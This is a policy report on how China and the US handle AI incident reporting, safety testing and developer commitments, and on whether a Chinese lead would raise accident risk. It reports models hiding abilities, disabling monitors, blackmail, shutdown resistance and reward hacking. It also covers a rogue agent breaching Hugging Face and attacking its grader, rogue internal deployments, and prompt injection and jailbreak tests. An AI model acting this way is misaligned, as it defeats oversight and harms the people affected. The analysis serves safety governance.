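| Prevention and preparedness | Response teams, rules for escalating a problem, training and drills | Safeguards tied to dangerous capabilities, and a dedicated channel between developers and the authorities |
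| Monitoring and early warning | Real-time checks on a model's inputs, outputs and traffic, with automatic alerts | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, and data centres that watch for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Grading the incident, containing it and reporting it | Cutting off internal as well as public access to a dangerous model |
| Recovery and reconstruction | An audit after the incident and updated procedures | Investigations that look for causes without assigning blame, and exercises based on past near misses |

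The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories taken from a national cybersecurity standard. Concordia AI groups these into harmful or illegal content, damage to data, and cyberattacks. A company grades an incident on four levels, based on the importance of the service and data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. The highest level, "especially major", covers events such as AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Next are "major" incidents, such as a mass leak of sensitive personal data, followed by "significant" and "general" ones.

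China has long graded emergencies in this way. *China's Management of Environmental Crises* describes how the country traditionally ranked incidents by severity and used the ranking to divide responsibility between the central government and localities. This system gives officials a clear procedure for events whose harm they can measure.

The procedure works less well for the early signs of losing control of a model. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records, the hospital could grade the lost data and the harm to patients. But a model that hid its abilities from testers would have damaged no data, cost the company nothing and harmed nobody, so it would receive the lowest grade or none. Concordia AI found that the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and loss of control not at all. It thinks the same teams and channels could later handle more serious risks, which is plausible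 if TC260 adds incident types for those risks.

### How quickly companies must report

The guidelines tell companies to notify regulators of significant incidents but are not binding. The legal duty comes from rules on cybersecurity incidents, which the CAC issued in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. According to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*, the rules cover all network operators in China, so they apply to AI companies even though they are not specifically about AI.

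An incident under these rules is an event that harms networks, information systems, data or business applications and has negative effects on the nation, society or the economy (DLA Piper, 2025). The cause can be an attack, a human error or a software defect, so the definition includes accidents. However, the typical example in CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* is a hacker who steals and publishes customers' data.

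A company must make its first report of a significant or more serious incident within four hours. The deadline can be as short as one hour in strictly regulated industries such as finance, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026). If a crime such as a break-in may have occurred, the company must also tell the local police within 24 hours. Flaws in network products must be reported to an MIIT database within two days.

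| Rules | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China's cyber-incident rules, in force since November 2025 | All network operators | 4 hours for significant incidents or worse, 1 hour in some industries |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
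| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Developers that sign it | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, longer for some other harms |

The European code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Developers that don't sign have to show this another way.

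China's four-hour deadline is by far the shortest. California allows 24 hours in an emergency and 15 days otherwise. A regulator who heard within hours that an AI agent was attacking other computers could do much more than one who heard two weeks later. But the laws cover different events, so the Chinese system is faster only for the incidents it covers.

Four hours is also rarely enough to find out why an AI system failed, so a company has to choose a severity grade before it understands the incident. The four-hour rule does not apply to incidents graded "general", the lowest grade. A manager who fears an investigation has a reason to choose that grade, just as provincial officials had a reason to keep reported deaths below the ceiling. To detect this, regulators could check whether an unusual number of incidents fall just short of "significant".

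Nor does a short deadline achieve anything if companies wait for permission to report, as the hospitals in Wuhan did.

### Near misses and the people who report them

Suppose a Chinese developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model switches off the software that monitors it. An engineer notices within minutes and shuts the model down, and nothing is damaged. Other developers would benefit greatly from hearing about this near miss.

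The company would almost certainly have no legal duty to tell the Chinese authorities. The cyber-incident rules apply to events that cause harm, and this one caused none. TC260's guidelines apply to companies that provide AI services, and this model has no users yet. If the model had exploited an unknown flaw in a commercial product, the rule on product flaws might require the company to report the flaw, but not the model's behaviour.

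California's law covers some near misses. Its list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues describe the wording of New York's law as nearly identical. The developer still decides whether the risk is "materially" higher, so a company that didn't want to report an incident could often argue that it didn't have to.

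Reporting near misses would matter more if China led. Chinese regulators now learn a great deal from failures in American models. The cases of blackmail and resistance to shutdown that CAICT cited, for example, involved American models, and the developers or outside testers had made them public. A Chinese developer at the frontier would be the first to see new kinds of failure, with no foreign report to warn it or its regulators. If it did not disclose its near misses, other developers, in China and abroad, would have to discover the same dangers themselves.

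An engineer could still report a near miss voluntarily, but this would be risky. Kelley told Joe Webster, in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, that whistleblowers have essentially no protection in China, and that people stay silent because the backlash is severe and the benefit small. She mainly cites the doctors who warned about SARS and Covid-19.

Chinese law gives some protection to people who report problems. The 2024 revision of the Emergency Response Law requires the authorities to keep confidential the identity of people who report official failures. Under a revised law on infectious diseases, in force since September 2025, people who report a suspected outbreak are not liable if an investigation rules it out, which addresses one of the fears that silenced people in Wuhan. Neither provision has been tested in a comparable crisis, and neither will help much if the police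 can still punish people for spreading rumours. No binding Chinese AI rule gives similar protection to an engineer who reports concerns about a model. By contrast, California's SB 53 protects employees who assess critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

Chinese experts disagree about how to treat the people involved in an accident. In June, Global Times (2026) published an article by a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, who feared a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. He wanted the developers of the most powerful models to publish standard safety reports, and the authorities to quickly identify and punish those responsible for a major accident. Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations without blame, because the people closest to an incident will then be more honest about it. They also note that under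 the EU's code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

A state can punish a company for hiding an accident and still protect the engineer who reports one. The inquiry into the Wenzhou crash held 54 people responsible and the railways became safer, so blame does not always stop people from fixing safety problems. But that crash happened in public view. An investigation of a near miss would depend on people who could have kept quiet, and threatening them with punishment would give them more reason to do so.

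### An assessment of 24 countries

China is one of many countries that lack a good system for reporting AI incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI by the end of August 2026. The three researchers led the assessment for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, CAICT and foreign universities. The World Internet Conference (2026) plans to publish such reports every year.

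The researchers checked public documents against 130 yes-or-no questions, which they combined into 22 indicators, each graded in five tiers from S (the highest) to D. A country has "relatively stable arrangements" on an indicator if it reaches S or A. About two-thirds of the countries reached that level for setting and updating standards, and about two-thirds for monitoring risks. Only around a quarter reached it for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, one of the weakest results in the study. Around 40 percent reached it for responding to incidents and learning from them.

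These proportions measure whether countries have certain arrangements and have used them, but give little indication of how well the arrangements work. The researchers also recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence, which can make secretive governments look less prepared than they are. Still, a body so close to the CAC has no obvious reason to exaggerate how weak incident reporting is. Its report also recommends that governments share information about near misses and hold joint emergency exercises.

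The assessment does not rank countries, and its discussion of the results does not single out China. To reach tier A on incident reporting, a country must have an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and public records since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific case. General cybersecurity rules don't count, so the four-hour deadline would not improve China's rating. Tier S also requires a country to have formal arrangements for sharing what it learns, and either to cover near misses explicitly or to have responded officially to incidents listed in public databases.

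## Safety tests of Chinese models and the practices of their developers

Few near misses become public in any country, so outsiders judge the safety of Chinese models mainly by testing them and watching what their developers do. Chinese models are easier to test than American ones because most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which a foreign government can download without permission. The tests reveal more about misuse than about accidents, because it is much easier to count how often a model answers dangerous questions than to find out whether it would escape its developer's control.

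### Concordia AI's risk index

The broadest comparison of Chinese and American models is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which Concordia AI launched in late 2025. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes tests of models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tests cover hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The first three mainly concern misuse.

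Each model gets a capability score for how much it could do in a dangerous field and a safety score for how well its safeguards work. The risk index combines the two, so it is highest for a capable model with weak safeguards. For hacking, the capability tests include finding flaws in software, and the safety tests include 31 known ways of using prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Concordia AI uses an honesty test as an early warning for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or plans.

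A weak model may look safe on an index like this only because it can't do much. If its developer took the lead without improving the safeguards, the risk would rise sharply. A low index is much better evidence that a developer is careful when its model is among the most capable, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's were in the first report.

| Model family | Country | Change in risk over the year to autumn 2025 |
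|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) | United States | Low and stable for all four dangers |
| Grok (xAI) | United States | Sharp rise for loss of control |
| DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba), MiniMax | China | Rose, then fell, for hacking, biology and chemistry |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | China | Steep rise for biology |

The two most consistent model families and the one with the sharp rise for loss of control were all American. The difference between Anthropic and xAI is a reason not to treat either country's developers as a group.

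The highest risk index reached by any model rose by 50 percent for loss of control during the year, compared with 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for hacking and 17 percent for chemistry. A single careless developer can raise these figures, because they measure only the riskiest model. The honesty results better represent the whole field, and they were poor. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30 percent of all the models tested scored below 50. Models that reason at length before answering were far more capable than the others but about equally safe.

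In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse dangerous questions, and these refusals help it pass China's registration tests. They have no equally simple way to train a model to be honest about its own plans, and no Chinese rule requires them to try. The findings also cover American developers, so the stagnation is not specific to China.

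In August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so changes in the tests could explain part of the rise. Growing capability is another likely cause, because hacking ability improved quickly in the spring. An index that includes capability can rise steeply even while safeguards improve.

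### Yellow lines and red lines

A threshold prevents accidents only if a developer acts when a model crosses it. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote rules for such action in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that they published it in July 2025, during the World AI Conference, and that the laboratory's tests built on the best international practice.

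The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable level of risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the yellow and red lines, it should strengthen the safeguards and control who uses the model. Above the red line, it should suspend development, release or both.

The laboratory applied these lines to hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Five of these seven areas are at least partly about loss of control, a much larger share than in the registration tests. In the first round of tests, no model crossed a red line, but some crossed yellow ones.

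Later tests by the laboratory found that deception could arise by accident. When between 1 and 5 percent of a model's training data was false or contaminated, an amount a developer could easily miss, the model became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. The laboratory also studied agents that expand their own memory and tools, because their behaviour can drift after the developer has finished testing them.

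This is the closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety policy, and it shows that Chinese researchers know how to write one. But it does not bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or any other company, and no regulator has adopted its red lines.

The laboratory's results also go out of date quickly. In late 2025 Concordia AI summarised a hacking test in which the laboratory and its academic partners gave seven frontier models realistic networks to attack. The models managed some simple tasks but did much worse on larger networks, and none got past real defences. The researchers concluded that AI did not yet pose a significant threat of this kind. By July 2026 Kimi K3 could sometimes complete "The Last Ones", although that network had no defenders.

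### Tests by the Chinese government

CAICT, the research academy under MIIT, assessed 15 open-weight coding models in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that nine came from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

CAICT tested for malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, as well as for misuse. The models did poorly on misuse. According to Concordia AI, non-experts obtained working attack code in about a third of their attempts. The models also refused fewer than 40 percent of the more sophisticated attempts to bypass their safeguards. As usual, CAICT published most of the results without names.

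Jeffrey Ding had concluded that CAICT's safety tests narrowed to hallucination in 2025, but he withdrew that conclusion after finding the coding assessments he had missed.

ChinAI also describes an ordinary malfunction that researchers at Peking University found in DeepSeek's R1. A harmless question about the distance between two paths in a tree diagram could start a chain of reasoning that the model was unable to stop. This wastes computing power and endangers nobody, but DeepSeek's own tests had evidently missed the fault in a widely used model.

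For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register models for testing in June and July. It planned to award certificates and publish the results afterwards. The programme covers products including coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for building models, and it measures how much programming AI does by itself. The certificates give companies a reason to take part, but a developer that expects a bad grade can stay away.

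CAICT acknowledged in a November 2025 report that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with Chinese laws and values. The China AI Safety and Development Association has not filled the gap in frontier testing. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently.

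### Tests by the American and British governments

Much of the public evidence on dangerous abilities in Chinese models therefore comes from CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain. Both have reasons to look for weaknesses in Chinese products, but they publish their methods and include results that favour Chinese developers.

In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in both security and performance. CAISI's July 2026 results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were more mixed. It had the model work in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether an attacker could hijack it. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 resisted an automated system that kept generating new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

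Hijacking is a form of misuse, but a model that follows its user's instructions is probably also less likely to cause an accident. This is one of the better results for a Chinese developer in the government tests.

GLM-5.2's safeguards against harmful requests were less consistent. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten other tasks from CAISI, which involved exploiting real software flaws but had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models did, but still much more often than the American models.

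Part of the gap with American models comes from how companies offer their products. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters in place, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service. This is a fair test of the danger, because anyone can run the model the same way. It is a less reliable guide to how carefully Z.ai would guard a model that it kept to itself.

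Safeguards on other recent Chinese models were even less effective. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests of open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task. The joint evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. According to Concordia AI, Moonshot had taken steps by late October to curb the use of Kimi for hacking.

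Weak safeguards do less harm on a model that trails the strongest ones. The lag reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives defenders time to repair flaws already found with stronger American models. They would not have that time if the Chinese model were the strongest in the world. A Chinese developer that took the lead with today's safeguards would therefore create more danger than it does now.

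The government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 measured what the models could do and what they refused to do, but not whether either model would deceive its developer or resist being shut down. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence about the risk of the most serious kind of accident.

### What companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and be more open about the results. A revised version followed in July 2025, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round, according to AI Frontiers.

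The commitments have no penalties, and the record on earlier promises gives some reason to doubt that developers will keep them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries, including Z.ai (then called Zhipu), agreed to publish frontier safety policies. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signers had kept the Seoul commitments. Compliance was also uneven among signers from other countries.

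In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, compared the safety policies that companies had published by 2025. These policies set out when a company will test its models and when it will halt development or release because its safeguards are inadequate. Twelve developers had published such a policy, and none of them was Chinese.

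Chinese law does not make up for the missing policies. Zhang Linghan said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese rules for frontier models rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. China's experience with SARS and Covid-19 gives little reason to expect timely reports.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks, publishes the most detailed comparison of companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The experts included Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the race models, and Yi Zeng, who co-led the assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference.

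| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | D- | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F |
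| Governance | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- |

The ninth company, Mistral of France, scored lowest. Z.ai and DeepSeek both did worse than in the previous edition, as did OpenAI and xAI.

Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where they beat Meta and xAI. That area includes standard tests of how models handle harmful requests, which Chinese registration also covers. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, and registration does not require such tests. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to the rules they operate under, not to safety leadership of their own.

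None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, and Z.ai was by then more than a year past the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. The index also criticises all three for leaving protection against catastrophic risks entirely to government guidance, which it calls "complete passivity".

The grades partly measure how much a company discloses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Z.ai answered the institute's survey but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A company with good private procedures could therefore get a bad grade. This is a weaker excuse for not publishing a frontier safety policy, because a company is under little pressure to keep a promise that outsiders cannot read.

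A published policy does not guarantee restraint either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. The race models predict this behavior for companies with close rivals, and it narrows the practical difference between an American company with a policy and a Chinese one without.

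Chinese companies do some safety work that they have not turned into formal policies. The institute credits Z.ai with procedures for responding to incidents and for reducing some threats from internal deployment. Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. It has also disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to pursue unintended goals.

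In October 2026 Concordia AI also reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, which the index does not grade. The department's value will depend on whether it can delay a release. Concordia AI also reported on how DeepSeek deals with reward hacking by agents, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted, for example by tampering with a test instead of fixing the program. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to prevent reward hacking, because customers want working programs, and preventing it could also reduce accidents.

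### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights. This is the clearest known case of a Chinese developer delaying the release of an open model for safety reasons.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. Its hacking ability rose along with its general programming skill. Z.ai's model card states that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had expected some improvement, though, since Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

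Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen give Z.ai's results beside those of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to organisations it has vetted.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

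GLM-5.3 was still well behind at exploiting flaws, but it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released two months earlier.

During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments while it finished its assessments. It also added one system to screen risky requests and another to monitor the model's work, and it trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai said that only verified users would get the most sensitive functions.

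Most of these protections work only on Z.ai's servers. The training to refuse comes with the weights, but AISI warns that people who have a model's weights can often reverse it easily. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

The delay helped mainly by giving defenders a head start. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. Two weeks is enough to repair some flaws but not to get every user to install the repairs.

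NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that Z.ai published the weights in late August. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the date as 25 August, which would make the delay 11 days and the release three days early. Other accounts describe a two-week delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model has 320 billion parameters and a licence that lets people modify it freely. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fit on four or five advanced chips, which means that many more organisations could run it than could run a model with 2 trillion parameters.

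Neither Reuters nor Axios mentioned a regulator in its report on the delay, and Z.ai presented the decision as its own. Officials may have been involved privately, but Chinese law did not require a safety test before a company published a model's weights. If Z.ai acted alone, the delay is encouraging evidence of one developer's caution, but it also shows how much the state had left to the company's judgment.

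Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He took it as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open models. The justification was also good publicity, because it presented the model as almost too capable to release. Z.ai's language resembled that of Anthropic's limited-access programme for Mythos.

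The delay also did Z.ai very little commercial harm. Its customers could wait 11 days or two weeks, and no competitor was likely to overtake it in that time. OpenAI and Anthropic accept a longer-lasting disadvantage by requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier, though his company competes with them.

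Z.ai was guarding mainly against misuse. Its published scores measure how well GLM-5.3 can attack a system when asked, not whether it would do so unasked. A recent American accident shows why unprompted attacks matter. According to Baptista and Chen, the AI company Hugging Face reported in July that a rogue agent running on a closed OpenAI model had broken into its systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model with weaker safeguards, to investigate and help contain the break-in, because the safeguards on leading American models made them decline to help.

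### Internal models and habits in the lead

The Hugging Face break-in became public because the agent reached another company's computers. Outsiders would know much less about a similar failure that stayed inside a developer. In spring 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without people's knowledge.

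METR's conclusion is worrying for the American companies, but they did allow an outside assessment. None of the four developers assessed was Chinese. Downloading a Chinese model after its release cannot replace such an assessment, because outsiders cannot tell from the weights what tools and permissions the model had inside the company, or whether anyone was monitoring it.

A Chinese lead might limit foreign testers' access to Chinese models. Releasing open weights helps a company that is behind win users from American companies that charge more. A company with the best model in the world would gain more by keeping the weights private and selling access. CAISI and AISI would then need cooperation from the company or the Chinese government to test the model as thoroughly as they test Chinese models now.

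Chinese developers' current behaviour may also depend on their being behind. When Z.ai found that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than expected, Anthropic had already shown one way to handle such a model, by giving defenders access first. A Chinese developer in the lead would have no such example to copy. It might have more money and time for safety research than a follower, but the leading American developers had both when they weakened their promises to pause.

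Chinese companies that rely on the government to manage catastrophic risks may change their safety practices less if they take the lead in AI, because the same officials would still regulate them. How cautious they were would then depend heavily on whether the CAC made tests for deception and loss of control part of registering a model.

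## Expert opinion on a Chinese lead compared with an American one

If no Chinese developer takes the lead in AI, American companies will almost certainly keep it. Whether a Chinese lead would increase the risk of accidents therefore depends on how it compares with an American lead, not just on how dangerous or well regulated it would be. Few experts compare the two directly. Most argue about whether the United States should hurry, and many are concerned with war or repression as well as accidents.

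### The case for an American lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants American companies to slow down but stay ahead. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

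Under Amodei's plan, companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply from a writer on AI and education, quotes his reason, which is that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", partly because Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Amodei also raises a serious concern that is separate from accidents, which is that even if China avoided those risks, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

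Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that, as in the race models, a close contest discourages caution, and that governments then hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation. The American lead in mid-2026 was probably four to seven months.

This reasoning would apply equally to a Chinese developer with a two-year lead. The case for an American lead therefore also depends on American companies using the time better than Chinese companies would. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. It also cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests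 when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show a difference in safeguards and openness, but they mostly concern misuse rather than accidents.

Amodei's own evidence about accidents comes from American companies. He was alarmed when agents running on an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He writes that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. American companies may be trying harder than Chinese ones to prevent such failures, but the phrase "carefully preventing" overstates their success.

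Amodei also has a commercial interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the current race, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. But Amodei's proposal would also work against Anthropic's interests by slowing the company down. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal within a day, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had recently argued against slowing down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump against it.

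It is also unclear whether Americans would use the time a lead gave them. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* replied that his domestic policy was much too slow for the danger he described. He expected powerful AI within a year or two, but California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly mild transparency law.

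Amodei (2026) later went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, which calls for laws that require testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and that limit how far AI may take over its own development. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If the United States passed such laws, an American lead would be considerably safer than it is now.

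In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026) of CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that the greatest risks of Chinese AI come from a party-state that tolerates no independent centres of power and can use any company for its own ends. He writes that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" but about political control. He also reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

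Remler wants governments to look at what Chinese systems can do instead of relying on an American lead to solve this. In his view, rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. The same approach applies to accidents, since a model in second place can also escape control.

Most of Remler's evidence concerns deliberate use of AI by the Chinese state or by criminals. He also says that China's rules keep AI systems visible to the state and subject to its oversight, which suggests an advantage in preventing accidents, since a government would need both to stop a system that was going wrong. His account of Chinese governance also fits poorly with version 2.0 of TC260's framework, which added a principle of preventing loss of control.

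### The case against racing

Other experts think the race is the main danger, whoever leads it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that races risks being overtaken, provoking a war or losing control of its own AI. If both sides think they must be first, they take time and money away from safety research, keep more secrets and stop cooperating. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome, because one developer can build a system that ten others consider too dangerous.

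Rendall and colleagues reject the argument that a lead makes AI development safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the leader can use part of it to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would stand by while the United States built superintelligence, or that the United States could then make China accept its safety rules without intolerable consequences. They also doubt that the American government would use its lead to improve safety, since the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI and shown little concern about alignment. The White House Accord of September 2026 partly answers this last doubt, but it is voluntary.

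The same doubts apply to a Chinese lead. The United States might attack a Chinese project that was close to success, as losing sides often do in Intelligence Rising. It would be no more willing to accept safety rules written in Beijing, and Chinese leaders might use their lead to pursue growth. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. An American government could react similarly to a Chinese lead.

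Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, doubts that China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that China has not shown the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race.

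Reports from Chinese companies give this some support. Chinese developers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026) that human-level AI meant a system "smart enough to do human work", and treated it as one long-term goal among several. People who think this way have less reason to see second place as a disaster, so they may take fewer risks to avoid it. But they may also take loss of control less seriously, because they don't expect a system that could outwit them.

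Public statements are weak evidence about secret projects. China's draft export controls of October 2026 were a step towards the technology controls that Rendall and colleagues had found missing. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start to race if it believes the United States is racing. Even Bauschard, who thinks Amodei exaggerates the Chinese danger, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. If American companies alone slowed down by more than their lead, they could create the close contest that most race models treat as especially dangerous.

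On this view, the effect of a Chinese lead would depend largely on how the United States responded. If the American government tried to speed up, as the players in RAND's exercises did, and also relaxed its safety demands, a Chinese lead could result in more accidents worldwide even if China were careful.

### Experts who expect Chinese restraint

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, thinks China may accept limits on AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects supporting statements. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global AI governance framework to be set up as soon as possible.

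Several leading Chinese scientists go much further than their government on AI risk. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he told a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, warned in 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, wants China and the United States to rebuild trust so they can deal with existential risks together.

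None of these scientists argues that a Chinese lead would be safer than an American one. They want cooperation whoever is ahead. MIRI also selected encouraging Chinese statements and did not compare them with China's actions. China made all of these statements while it was behind, and a country that is behind often benefits if everyone slows down. If China took the lead, its leaders might find restraint less attractive because it would mean giving up an advantage.

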